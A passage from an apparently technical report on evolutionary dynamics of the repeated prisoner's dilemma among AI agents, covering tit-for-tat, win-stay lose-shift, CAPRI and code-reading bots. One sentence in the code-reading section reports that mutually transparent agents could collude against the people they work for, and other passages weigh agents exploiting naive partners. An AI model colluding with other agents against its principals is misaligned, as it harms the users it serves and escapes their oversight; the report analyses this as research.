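| TFT | C D C D | D C D C | 0 4 0 4 | 1.71 |
| TF2T | C C C C | D C C C | 0 3 3 3 | 2.25 |

Suspicious tit-for-tat (STFT) defects in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Tit-for-tat (TFT) punishes that defection, and the two agents then take turns retaliating. Tit-for-two-tats (TF2T) overlooks it, and STFT cooperates from then on. If mutation keeps a few STFT agents in the population, TF2T earns slightly more than TFT and spreads as TFT declines, even without drift.

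A pure strategy always responds to a given unexpected move in the same way. Some third strategy will reward the opposite response, so a near-copy of the residents that gives the opposite response gains an advantage once the third strategy is present. With the payoffs used here, the proof applies whenever δ exceeds 1/3. Brembs reports that Lorberbaum extended it to randomising strategies in 1994.

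Axelrod and his critics defined stability differently, so he was not simply wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* credits Bendor and Swistak with clearing up the confusion. Under their weaker definition, a strategy is stable if a small enough group of invaders, even a mixed one, can't drive it to extinction. Many strategies meet this definition, so Bendor and Swistak compare them by how large an invasion each can withstand. No population can resist every invading group as large as itself, but in very long games TFT comes close to that limit, as does any other strategy that never defects first and always retaliates at once. However, a series of small invasions, each harmless by itself, can reduce the residents to less than half of the population.

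### Harmless drift and dangerous drift

Neutral newcomers matter only if they let something else in. Matthijs van Veelen made this distinction precise in *Robustness against indirect invasions* (2012). Write U(Q, P) for what strategy Q earns against strategy P. Q is a neutral mutant of P if

U(Q, P) = U(P, P) and U(Q, Q) = U(P, Q).

A mutant strategy Q has an advantage over a resident strategy P if U(Q, P) is greater than U(P, P), or if those two are equal and U(Q, Q) is greater than U(P, Q), where U(Q, P) is the payoff to Q when it plays against P. A strategy is robust against indirect invasions if no chain of neutral mutants leads from it to a strategy over which another mutant has an advantage. Tit-for-tat (TFT) is not robust because unconditional cooperation (ALLC) is its neutral mutant, and unconditional defection (ALLD) can invade ALLC.

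Suppose instead that the only alternatives to TFT were ALLD and grim trigger, which cooperates until its partner defects once and then defects forever. TFT and grim trigger are neutral to each other, so their shares would drift. But at δ = 0.9 a defector earns 1.3 against either, so it could not invade any mixture of the two, and TFT would be robust. Van Veelen showed that robust strategies belong to sets like this one, where a population can drift within the set but returns to it after a small disturbance.

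*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) then proved that no strategy in the full repeated prisoner's dilemma has this robustness if δ is large enough. Every equilibrium has a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage. The theorem also covers other repeated games in which individual and collective interests conflict.

### Why every equilibrium has an exit

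Two TFT agents cooperate in every round, so neither sees how the other would respond to a defection. Defection is unprofitable only because it would be punished, but while everyone cooperates, a mutant that wouldn't punish it earns the same payoff as the others. A second mutant can then profit by defecting against the first. Where agents cooperate less than fully, a neutral mutant can instead reward unexpected cooperation, which makes it profitable for another mutant to cooperate more. *In and out of equilibrium* (2010), the earlier version of the paper, finds that populations can generally leave an equilibrium towards either more or less cooperation.

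ALLC is the simplest case because it drops punishment altogether. A population can also lose its punishment gradually. As Tkadlec and colleagues point out, strategies that always answer cooperation with cooperation are all neutral to one another, however often they forgive a defection. If the agents in a population forgive with an average probability q̄, a rare defector earns

1 + 3(1 − δ) + 3δq̄.

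The first defector's payoff exceeds 3 when q̄ is greater than 1 − 1/(3δ), which is also the invasion threshold x* for naive cooperators. At δ = 0.75, the first defector earns 3.1 either in a population of 60% ALLC and 40% TFT or in one where every agent forgives 60% of defections. In the mixed population, defectors never exceed about 1%, because TFT grows at their expense. The uniformly forgiving population has no stricter agents to replace the defectors, so they take over completely, even though the population had no naive cooperators.

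At δ = 0.75, TF2T resists ALLD but not an agent that defects in every odd-numbered round. ALLD earns only 2.31 against TF2T, below the 3 that residents earn. The alternating agent never defects twice in a row, so TF2T never punishes it, and it earns 3.57. It earns just 2.29 against TFT, so it can invade a mixture of TFT and TF2T only once TF2T makes up 56% of the population. ALLD needs the same share of ALLC to invade a mixture of TFT and ALLC. An AI agent could therefore pass a test against a constant defector and still be easy for a more selective defector to exploit.

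Defection is vulnerable in the same way, because STFT earns the same as ALLD among defectors and can spread by drift. García and van Veelen show that once STFT is common enough, a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then plays TFT can invade. It earns nothing in the first round, but its STFT partner copies its first move, and both cooperate from the second round on. With δ = 0.75, the invading strategy earns 2.25 against STFT and 0.56 against ALLD, so STFT must make up at least 26% of the population for the invader to earn more than the defectors' 1 point. In a large population, ALLD then disappears, leaving about 83% playing the invading strategy and 17% playing STFT.

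| Residents | Neutral newcomer | Invader | Newcomer's share needed, δ = 0.75 | Newcomer's share needed, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | ALLC | ALLD | 56% | 63% |
| TFT | TF2T | Defects every other round | 56% | 63% |
| ALLD | STFT | Cooperates twice, then TFT | 26% | 10% |

Longer games make it harder for a population to move away from cooperation and easier for it to move away from defection, but both shifts remain possible.

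### Do populations find the exits?

The mutants in a theorem about all possible strategies might be too contrived to ever appear. To check, García and van Veelen simulated populations whose strategies were finite automata, machines in which each internal state specifies a move and which state to enter after the partner's reply. TFT needs two states and ALLC one. The simulations set no upper limit on the number of states, so an automaton could approximate any deterministic strategy as closely as desired.

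The simulations used the same payoffs as this report, with δ = 0.75 and populations of 512 and 1,024. In each generation, the agents paired up at random and played, and the next generation copied them in proportion to their payoffs. Each new agent had a 0.0001 chance of mutating, so the larger population produced a mutant about once every ten generations. A mutation added or deleted a state, changed the move in one state, or redirected one transition. Cooperation rose and collapsed repeatedly in both populations, with smoother swings in the larger one.

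Because most mutants disappear almost immediately, García and van Veelen classified these swings by describing each population as the smallest set of strategies that made up at least 90% of it. A population with 65% of strategy A, 30% of B and 5% of C counted as a mixture of A and B. They recorded a transition only when this set changed, then checked whether each new strategy was neutral, advantageous or disadvantageous when it entered. If one or more neutral strategies followed an equilibrium and an advantageous one came next, they counted the whole sequence as a single indirect invasion. If the sequence ended with a disadvantageous strategy, they counted it as another kind of exit.

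Indirect invasions made up more than 80% of the transitions in populations above 500, and up to 100% at 1,000. In smaller populations, disadvantageous mutants more often take over by chance. A separate algorithm computed the best reply to each pure strategy and confirmed that large populations spent almost all their time at Nash equilibria.

García and van Veelen conclude that smarter strategies would not end the cycles, since the theorem covers every deterministic strategy, including ones that no computer could run. Greater capability alone would therefore not make an AI agent's policy immune. García and van Veelen think that how agents come up with new strategies affects the level of cooperation more.

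### Where the theorem stops

The theorem guarantees an exit but doesn't specify how long a population will take to find it. *In and out of equilibrium* notes that exits could be rare compared with the number of possible strategies, but its simulations suggest that a reasonable mutation process finds them. It also predicts that populations will be fairly cooperative on average despite their instability.

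Some strategies take far fewer mutations to leave than others. In the automaton simulations, changing the move in TFT's defecting state turns it into ALLC, and one more such change can turn a one-state ALLC into ALLD. Leaving ALLD through STFT requires at least one extra state and the right transitions. Among AI agents, deleting an instruction to retaliate from a prompt may be as small a change as the one from TFT to ALLC.

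André, in *Evolutionary parsimony*, doubts that such routes matter much in biology. He thinks real organisms are unlikely to produce a strictly neutral mutant, and that rare mutants cause only weak selection. Exact neutrality is probably rare among AI agents too, but that protects retaliators only where they have the advantage, not where the effort of checking on partners favours ALLC.

The theorem also assumes that any strategy can enter the population. A marketplace that admitted only a few approved policies might exclude either the neutral newcomer or the invader, as in the example with grim trigger. But even among strategies that remember only one round, evolutionary stability is rare, because so many of them are neutral to one another. Stewart and Plotkin, in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014), therefore use a weaker standard called evolutionary robustness. A strategy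 is robust if no single mutant is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant would be. Under strong selection, this condition is the same as the one for a Nash equilibrium, so a robust strategy can still fall to two mutants in succession. The theorem also assumes random matching, so agents that can choose their partners may escape the result.

Whether a conditional strategy can be immune depends most on whether agents make mistakes. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) reports that stepping-stone invasions are always possible unless agents sometimes make mistakes. If any move can go wrong, every sequence of moves happens occasionally, so an agent's response to defection is tested. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) shows that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the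 best response to itself after every possible history. ALLD and a modified version of TFT both satisfy this condition.

Ordinary TFT is not immune, because an accidental defection starts a feud between two TFT agents. At δ = 0.9, an agent that retaliates after the other's accidental defection gets a normalised payoff of 2.11, while one that lets it pass gets 3.

Lorberbaum and colleagues suggest in *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* that the earlier negative results may be a technicality that depends on implausibly perfect players. They required every agent to have at least a small chance e of making either move in any situation. When e is small enough, exactly three strategies with a memory of one round are evolutionarily stable: ALLD, WSLS (win-stay, lose-shift), and a strategy that cooperates only after both players have cooperated.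 An agent that deviates against WSLS gains one point immediately but loses two in the next round, when both agents defect. WSLS also resists invasion by ALLC, because it keeps exploiting a naive partner after an accidental defection.

So a conditional cooperator can be immune to small invasions if mistakes happen. But the same result implies that ALLD is stable too, so a population that has already collapsed becomes harder to rescue. The result also assumes that all agents have the same minimum error rate, which is unlikely because new AI models keep becoming more reliable. And if mistakes are rare, the protection may be too weak to outweigh chance in a finite population. Suppose the ability to respond well to a mistake is worth 2 points but matters only once in 1,000 rounds. Agents that have lost it earn 0.002 points per round less than the others, and with β = 1, selection reliably removes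 them only in populations much larger than 500.

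## Should agents exploit naive cooperators to keep them rare?

Conditional cooperators can most directly stop naive cooperators (ALLC) from drifting into a population by exploiting them. If ALLC earns less than the residents, selection tends to remove it before it is common enough to let defectors (ALLD) in. García and van Veelen proved that no strategy can block every indirect invasion when agents make no mistakes, but a strategy can still block the one through ALLC.

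### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) first attracted attention when it did unexpectedly well in the simulations of *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993). Mistakes can lead it to exploit naive cooperators. Suppose a WSLS agent accidentally defects while it and a naive cooperator are cooperating. It earns 4 points, which counts as a good payoff, so it keeps defecting against the naive cooperator until one of them makes another mistake. If the WSLS agent accidentally cooperates, it earns 3 and continues cooperating. If the naive cooperator accidentally defects, the WSLS agent earns 1 and switches to cooperation. A later mistake by either agent starts the exploitation again, so in an endless game they spend half their time cooperating with each other and half with the WSLS agent exploiting the naive cooperator.

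The table gives the average payoff per round for the strategy on the left in an endless game with very rare mistakes. The payoffs come from formulas that Imhof and colleagues derived in 2007.

| | Against WSLS | Against ALLC | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSLS | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| ALLC | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| ALLD | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |

WSLS earns more than ALLC against every partner in the table, so ALLC is at a disadvantage in any mixture of the three.

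Shorter games leave less time for mistakes. With δ = 0.9 and 1% of moves going wrong, a lone naive cooperator in a WSLS population earns 2.59, while the residents earn 2.95. Among tit-for-tat (TFT) agents with the same error rate, it earns 0.12 more than the residents. With β = 1, a naive cooperator takes over a WSLS population of 20 about once in 700 attempts, versus once in 20 for a neutral newcomer. This protection weakens as agents make fewer mistakes. At a 0.1% error rate, the naive cooperator's disadvantage shrinks from 0.35 points to 0.05.

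WSLS is weaker against defectors. Because it cooperates with them every second round, they average (T + P)/2, and a WSLS population can keep them out only if

R > (T + P)/2,

which in the donation game means that the benefit must be more than twice the cost. The payoffs used here meet this condition, with 3 against 2.5. In Axelrod's tournaments T was 5, which makes the two sides equal, and mistakes then tip the balance. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* works through a case with one mistake per thousand moves, in which defectors earn 2.999 against WSLS and WSLS agents earn 2.995 with each other.

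WSLS is also bad at restoring cooperation. In an endless game with a benefit of three times the cost, it earns more than ALLD only once it makes up more than half the population. Imhof and colleagues found that in large populations of ALLC, ALLD and WSLS, WSLS prevails only if the benefit-to-cost ratio is above 3, or somewhat higher when selection is strong. Adding TFT lowers this threshold to 2, because TFT can displace ALLD and WSLS can then displace TFT. With all four strategies and 10,000 agents, the population spent 96.5% of its time at WSLS when the ratio was 2.5, but 92% at ALLD when it was 2.

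These results assume that both agents move at once. In many trades, one agent pays and then the other delivers, and when agents take turns, two WSLS agents no longer recover from mistakes. In a payoff table from *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, a WSLS agent earns 106.5 points against another WSLS agent, while a naive cooperator earns 190 against another naive cooperator. Forgiver, a strategy that punishes a defection once and then tries to cooperate again, earns 174.8 against itself. It beats a naive cooperator by 194.3 to 177.2, but 177.2 is more than Forgiver agents earn from each other, so naive cooperators could spread among them. To stop naive cooperators, the resident agents have to push the cooperators' payoff below what residents earn from each other, which is harder than outscoring them.

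### Three criteria for a better strategy

In *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, Yi, Baek and Choi (2016) searched for a strategy that exploits naive cooperators without letting defectors exploit it. They required it to meet three criteria.

A strategy is efficient if two agents that use it cooperate almost all the time when mistakes are rare. It is defensible if no partner can repeatedly gain at its expense and so earn more than it does over a long game. It is distinguishable if it earns strictly more than a naive cooperator when the two meet, even as mistakes become very rare. None of the familiar strategies meets all three criteria.

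| Strategy | Efficient | Defensible | Distinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | Yes | No | No |
| ALLD | No | Yes | Yes |
| TFT | No | Yes | No |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | Yes | No | No |
| WSLS | Yes | No | Yes |

Efficiency and defensibility are hard to combine because an agent has to forgive accidental defections and punish deliberate ones without knowing which it has just seen. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, call a strategy that is both efficient and defensible a friendly rival. None of the 16 pure strategies that remember one round is a friendly rival. Of the 65,536 that remember two rounds, 7,639 are efficient and 2,144 are defensible, but only eight are both, and four of those are also distinguishable.

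The four differ only in what they do after both agents defect by mistake in the same round. Yi and colleagues picked the one that recovers best and named it TFT-ATFT. It plays TFT until it defects by mistake, then switches to anti-tit-for-tat (ATFT), doing the opposite of its partner's last move. It returns to TFT once both agents are cooperating again, or if the partner keeps defecting while TFT-ATFT cooperates. It needs two rounds of memory because it can only recognise its own mistake by comparing its last move with the one TFT would have made.

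When one of two TFT-ATFT agents defects by mistake, the agent at fault plays D, D, C, C and its partner plays C, D, D, C. Each has exploited the other once, and cooperation resumes. A naive partner keeps cooperating after the mistake, and the TFT-ATFT agent does the opposite, so it goes on defecting until another mistake happens.

Yi and colleagues added TFT-ATFT to the 16 one-round strategies in a replicator equation with mutation and a 1% error rate. TFT-ATFT took over nearly the whole population from 99.3% of 4,854 starting mixtures. However, they assumed games long enough to contain many mistakes. With the same error rate and an average of ten rounds per game, about 83% of pairs would finish without a mistake.

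### CAPRI

Strategies with three rounds of memory can recover faster. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of them, and Murase and Baek used a supercomputer to identify every friendly rival among them, about 7 trillion in all, of which 4.3 trillion are also distinguishable. They picked out one that people can understand and named it CAPRI after the initials of its five rules:

1. Cooperate if both agents have been cooperating.
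2. Accept punishment after defecting by mistake, by cooperating while the partner retaliates.
3. Punish a partner that breaks off cooperation by defecting once, then cooperate again.
4. Recover cooperation if either agent cooperates while both have been defecting.
5. In all other cases, defect.

The table shows how this works in five rounds that follow a spell of mutual cooperation.

| What happens in the first round | CAPRI's moves | Partner's moves |
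|---|---|---|
| CAPRI defects by mistake against another CAPRI agent | D C C C C | C D C C C |
| CAPRI defects by mistake against a naive cooperator | D C D D D | C C C C C |
| The partner starts to defect permanently | C D D D D | D D D D D |

When a CAPRI agent defects by mistake, another CAPRI agent punishes it once, and both are cooperating again by the third round. If a naive cooperator leaves the defection unpunished, none of CAPRI's first four rules applies, so the CAPRI agent follows the fifth and keeps defecting. This ends only if two more mistakes happen close together. In a long game with rare mistakes, CAPRI therefore exploits a naive cooperator almost all the time, whereas WSLS does so half the time and TFT-ATFT a third of the time.

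Murase and Baek tested CAPRI in a population where the other strategies respond only to the partner's last move, with various probabilities of cooperating. The default settings were 50 agents, a benefit three times the cost, and one mistake per thousand moves. CAPRI dominated at almost all benefits, population sizes and error rates, and it did better than TFT-ATFT when both were available. It was less common in populations of two and when mistakes were extremely rare. They also proved that friendly rivals are evolutionarily robust, meaning that no mutant has an advantage over them, though some may do equally well.

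The approach extends to groups. In a public goods game, each of n players decides whether to put a token into a common pool, which is then multiplied and shared equally. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (Murase and Baek, 2020) extends CAPRI to any number of players. This version needs a memory of 2n − 1 rounds, which is five rounds for three players and seven for four. It exploits naive cooperators only after defecting by mistake n times in a row. With three players and a 1% error rate, a given agent would do that about once in a million rounds, so ALLC could drift for a long time before being exploited.

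### What exploitation costs

The user of a naive cooperator does about as badly against CAPRI as against ALLD. In a long game, either strategy ends up taking 4 points per round and leaves the user with none. The pair's total also falls from 6 points per round to 4. This would harm few users while naive cooperators were rare, but it would harm many if CAPRI agents entered a market where naive cooperators were already common.

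A designer who only wanted to deter drift could choose a far milder penalty than CAPRI's. Suppose the residents of a population of 100, with β = 1, defect against naive cooperators in one round out of 60 and cooperate in the rest. A lone naive cooperator then loses only 0.05 of its 3 points per round, but its chance of taking over falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

The difficulty is telling which partners are naive. An agent could occasionally defect to see whether its partner retaliates. A TFT partner will retaliate in the next round, and if the agent cooperates in that round, each of them earns 4 points over the two rounds instead of 6. In a ten-round game, one test lowers both players' scores by an average of 0.2 points per round, four times the penalty in the example above. A stricter partner might never cooperate again, since it can't distinguish a test from an attempt to exploit it.

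Axelrod attributed TFT's success partly to its never defecting first and not trying to outdo its partner. An agent that deliberately tests its partners and exploits the naive ones gives up both properties. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the tournament 25,000 times with the surviving code. TFT won 63% of the runs, but they also found that the original set of entries was especially favourable to it. A tournament like this measures only what a strategy earns against a fixed set of opponents, so its results don't include the long-run benefit of keeping naive cooperators rare.

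WSLS, TFT-ATFT and CAPRI wait for accidents instead of deliberately testing their partners, but they can still misjudge them. If a CAPRI agent defects by mistake against tit-for-two-tats (TF2T), the TF2T agent overlooks it, so the CAPRI agent treats it like a naive cooperator and keeps defecting. After two further defections in a row, the TF2T agent retaliates, and both then defect until one of them cooperates by accident. Overlooking one lapse is sensible when a delivery is late or a request is misunderstood, so a market of CAPRI agents would penalise some of the conditional cooperators it was meant to protect.

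### Agents that read each other's code

An agent that could read its partner's code would not need a test or an accident to identify a naive cooperator. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's code before playing a single round. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, so they are the one-round versions of ALLC and ALLD. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

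Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each is waiting for a proof about the other. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. The statement "both FairBots cooperate" meets this condition, because if a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate. By the theorem, such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate.

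Barasz and colleagues allowed proofs of any length, but no real program could search through them all. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) showed that FairBots with a limit on proof length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) reports that researchers have since checked such cooperation proofs by computer, but that finding an explicit figure for how high the limit must be is still an open problem.

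FairBot has the same weakness as TFT. It cooperates with CooperateBot, so both earn 3 and CooperateBot can spread by drift. DefectBot earns 1 from FairBot and 4 from CooperateBot, so it can invade once CooperateBot makes up more than two thirds of the population.

PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its partner will cooperate with it and that its partner would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it and earns 4. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, and no partner can exploit it. The second proof has to assume that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, because otherwise PrudentBot could never show that another proof-seeking agent would fail to find a proof that DefectBot cooperates.

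Barasz and colleagues proved that an agent needs some such question about a third party if it is to provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. Agents of the simplest class base their move only on what they can prove about how the partner will treat them. If such an agent provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, and so does CooperateBot. The agent has the same evidence about both, so it must treat them alike. TFT has a similar problem until someone defects, but PrudentBot can identify a naive partner without any defection.

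Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that cooperating with a trusting partner can look like a virtue, but they think this intuition comes from treating programs as people. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus, which in a sense cooperates with its host by not mutating into something that would put the host in hospital. Nobody would feel obliged to repay the virus by infecting friends. Many things benefit an agent regardless of how it behaves, and returning the favour to all of them would be wasteful.

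The argument is persuasive about viruses, but when a naive agent in a market is exploited, the person it acts for bears the loss. Barasz and colleagues note that the case would be different if we cared about the virus's welfare as much as our friends' welfare. They show that an agent need not reciprocate unconditional cooperation, but not that it may take advantage of someone's badly designed assistant.

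PrudentBot can also mistake a fair agent for a naive one. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) considers a version of FairBot that cooperates at random with a small probability and otherwise runs its partner's program and copies the result. The random cooperation stops two such agents from simulating each other forever, but it also makes them occasionally cooperate with DefectBot. If this happens 5% of the time, a PrudentBot that requires a 99% chance of defection against DefectBot will refuse to cooperate with them, while one that requires 90% will cooperate.

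All of this assumes that agents can reliably read and analyse each other's code, an assumption Barasz and colleagues call artificial. Language models have played games in which they read each other's programs, but they judge a program without formally proving what it will do. Making agents readable enough to identify naive cooperators would also carry a risk, because according to Levine, agents transparent to one another could collude against the people they work for.

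### Stepping stones other than ALLC

Even a strategy that exploits naive cooperators can be replaced by a newcomer that does equally well. PrudentBot and FairBot always cooperate with each other, so FairBot can drift into a population of PrudentBots. CooperateBot does badly while PrudentBots are common, but its disadvantage shrinks as they become rarer. In a large population with 1% PrudentBots and 99% FairBots, its disadvantage is only 0.03 points. Once the last PrudentBot is gone, CooperateBot can drift in and DefectBot can follow.

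CAPRI has the same problem. Murase and Baek found that when only two agents play, their group version of CAPRI earns no more than a strategy that cooperates unless both agents defected in the previous round. That strategy can spread by drift, and WSLS can then invade it, although WSLS earns less than CAPRI when the two meet directly.

A wider set of strategies contains many more of these stepping stones. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, let mutation produce any pure strategy with up to three rounds of memory. When everyone played everyone else, friendly rivals made up about 0.1% of the population. They are very rare among the possible strategies, so mutation seldom produces one, and efficient strategies that tie with them can replace them by drift. WSLS was also easier to displace than among one-round strategies.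 CAPRI's success in the earlier simulations therefore depended a lot on which strategies it faced.

Friendly rivals did much better when Murase and Baek split the population into 1,000 pairs. Agents played only within their pair but sometimes copied agents from other pairs. A strategy can take over a pair only if it doesn't lose to its partner, and it can spread between pairs only if it earns a high payoff, which requires cooperation. Friendly rivals meet both conditions, and cooperation came close to 100% even when its benefit was low. They were most common when mutation was frequent, because new mutants included uncooperative strategies that drove out many of the stepping stones before the stepping stones could replace the friendly rivals.

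## Does variety among agents protect cooperation?

Tit-for-tat (TFT) earns more than unconditional cooperation (ALLC) only when there are defectors (ALLD) to withhold cooperation from. If a few defectors are always present, naive cooperators keep losing payoff by helping them and can't spread unchecked. A population can therefore be safer with a small, steady supply of defectors than with none. Mutation provides this supply when users try policies at random, and a marketplace operator could also add defectors deliberately.

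### How many defectors it takes

Suppose that a fixed share d of all agents always defect. TFT earns δ(P − S) more per round than ALLC against a defector and the same against every other partner, so its overall advantage is

dδ(P − S).

Being conditional also has a cost of k points per round, whether it comes from checking on partners or from feuds after mistakes. TFT holds its ground if its advantage exceeds this cost, which requires

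d > k / (δ(P − S)).

With the payoffs used here, P − S is 1. If δ is 0.75 and k is 0.03, TFT spreads when defectors make up more than 4% of the population, and ALLC spreads when they make up less. At exactly 4%, both strategies earn 2.88 points per round. An ALLC agent loses 0.12 to defectors, while a TFT agent loses 0.09 to defectors and 0.03 to checking.

The shares of TFT and ALLC don't appear in the condition, so the penalty for being naive is the same whether naive cooperators are rare or common. But a small share of defectors can offset only a small loss from checking or feuds. In the earlier example, where checking lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1 points and δ = 0.9, 11% of agents would have to be defectors. If checking didn't lower payoffs but 1% of moves went wrong, feuds alone would raise the required share to about 12%.

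Even a tiny penalty for complexity matters if nothing offsets it. Van Veelen and García (2012) studied repeated games that slightly reduced the payoffs of more complex strategies in *In and out of equilibrium II*. Always defecting (ALLD) was then the only evolutionarily stable strategy, and "almost neutral" mutants could open the way for indirect invasions, just as exactly neutral ones do.

Defectors also have to be replenished, because TFT drives them out and ALLC is then no longer penalized. Toupo and colleagues tested how little mutation is enough to prevent this by adding one kind at a time to the replicator equation, such as ALLD turning into ALLC. They found that any of the six possible kinds could produce a lasting cycle with substantial cooperation. This happened even when the only mutation turned TFT agents into naive cooperators, because defectors survived by exploiting them and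 limited the spread of ALLC. With that mutation, some combinations of the mutation rate and the payoff deducted for playing TFT gave a steady mixture instead of a cycle, although a population that started too close to ALLD still ended there. When the deduction was large and mutation was frequent, ALLD wiped out the other two strategies.

### The best mutation rate

Tkadlec and colleagues varied the mutation rate in populations of 100 and 200 agents playing an endlessly repeated donation game. An agent's probability of cooperating depended on its partner's last move and could take any value. Every agent could change its strategy once per generation, by mutation or by copying.

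When the mutation rate is 1, every agent behaves at random, so half of all moves are cooperative. As mutation becomes less frequent, cooperation first falls towards zero because selection favours defectors that exploit the many random cooperators. Cooperation jumps to nearly 100% at a mutation rate of around 0.1, then drops towards zero again at around 0.0001. The best rates for 100 agents were between 0.01 and 0.03, or between 0.03 and 0.05 if agents could also respond to their own last move.

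To find out why, Tkadlec and colleagues reduced the model to ALLD, ALLC and a generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) that forgives 10% of defections. The table shows the outcomes for 100 agents when cooperating costs 70% of the benefit it creates.

| Mutation rate | Typical population | Share of moves that are cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A third of each strategy | 57% |
| 0.025 to 0.06 | Mostly GTFT | About 90% |
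| 0.004 or less | Nearly always all ALLD | Close to 0 |

At a mutation rate of 0.03, one new defector appears per generation on average, so naive cooperators (ALLC) are almost always at a disadvantage. At a rate of 0.004, a new defector appears only every seven or eight generations. In between, ALLC and generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) earn the same payoff, so their shares of the population drift randomly.

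Mutation also makes defection less stable. A few GTFT agents among defectors do badly, but if mutation keeps adding more, they can become numerous enough to benefit from cooperating with each other.

Another simulation shows that cooperation collapses at low mutation rates because populations of GTFT agents drift towards naive cooperation (ALLC). When Tkadlec and colleagues replaced ALLC with a second copy of ALLD, two thirds of all mutants were defectors, yet cooperation was high at all sufficiently low mutation rates, including those at which it had collapsed before.

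### Why forgiveness makes recovery harder

Tkadlec and colleagues proved that when mutations are extremely rare, a large enough population with the same three strategies spends nearly all its time at ALLD, whatever the cost of cooperation and however forgiving GTFT is. As with TFT, the chance of recovering from ALLD shrinks exponentially as the population grows, while the chances of the two steps towards collapse shrink no faster than 1/N. Without ALLC, the outcome would depend on how forgiving GTFT is. If the benefit is three times the cost, a large population with only ALLD and GTFT would nearly always cooperate as long as GTFT forgave less than half of all defections.

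In the 2005 model by Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, a finite population could instead spend most of its time close to TFT. The two results differ mainly because a defector can exploit GTFT for the whole game, but TFT only in the first round. A GTFT agent that forgives 10% of defections keeps losing to a defector in one round out of ten.

Forgiveness prevents feuds while a population is cooperating, but it makes cooperation much harder to restore after a collapse, even among 100 agents. With the settings in the table above and very rare mutations, at least 28 agents must play GTFT before it earns more than ALLD. A lone GTFT agent takes over about once in 225,000 attempts, compared with about once in eight for a lone TFT agent that opens with cooperation. ALLD also beats ordinary TFT in large enough populations, but forgiveness lowers the population size at which ALLD wins.

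### What changes in larger populations

Large populations are the most vulnerable only if mutations are so rare that each new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. At a mutation rate of 1%, a population of 1,000 gets ten new strategies in every generation and is never uniform. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) simulates populations like this with up to 100,000 agents. To make that feasible, each agent chooses only one partner per generation instead of playing everyone.

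The longest runs used a donation game in which a cooperator gives up 0.95 points for every point the other player gains. Nowak counted a population as cooperative from when its average payoff rose above 90% of the maximum until it fell below 70%. Cooperative periods usually ended because conditional cooperators drifted into being too lenient. The same erosion therefore also occurs when agents can choose from a continuous range of strategies, where ALLC (always cooperate) is only the extreme case.

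Whether mutation made these periods longer depended on population size. Among 100 agents, more mutation always shortened them. Among 500, the periods first shortened as mutation increased, then lengthened to about 15,000 generations at a mutation rate of 0.0005, still slightly shorter than with very rare mutation. Cooperative periods became longer than with very rare mutation only among 1,000 agents, where they lasted about 50,000 generations at a rate of 0.0003, roughly 2.5 times as long. Nowak's explanation is that a large population can hold a diverse community of strategies, which slows the drift towards ALLC, while in a small population the same mutants mostly disrupt cooperation.

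Mutation also shortens periods of defection, so a population of 100 agents can spend a larger share of its time cooperating even though each cooperative period is shorter. With very rare mutation, periods of defection lasted about 270,000 generations among 100 agents and 80,000 among 1,000. At a mutation rate of 0.005, they lasted only a few hundred generations.

A population of 1,000 agents under fairly strong selection cooperated more than 90% of the time at mutation rates between 0.0003 and 0.04. The benefit of variety disappeared at a rate of about 0.05. Above that rate, the population spent nearly all its time in an intermediate state, because random changes undid cooperative strategies faster than selection could spread them.

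Population size made a large difference when the cost of cooperating was high. With the cost again at about 95% of the benefit, agents that remembered two rounds cooperated in 54% of moves in a typical population of 100, 97% in one of 1,000 and 99% in one of 10,000. Populations of 1,000 and 10,000 maintained high cooperation even when the cost was 99.7% of the benefit, but cooperation collapsed at 99.8%.

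These figures come from games that never end, and the finite games Nowak checked lasted 1,000 rounds on average. When the cost of cooperating is 99.7% of the benefit, TFT agents earn more with each other than a defector earns against them only if games last more than 333 rounds on average. Agents that interact ten times can't sustain cooperation by reciprocity alone if the cost is more than 90% of the benefit, however diverse they are.

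The kind of variety also matters. Nowak drew new strategies from the whole range of possibilities and favoured extreme ones, which almost always or almost never cooperate in a given situation. Without that bias, the process worked much less well. Users who make small edits to similar prompts may therefore produce little useful variety, particularly if their agents all run on the same few models.

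### Planting defectors on purpose

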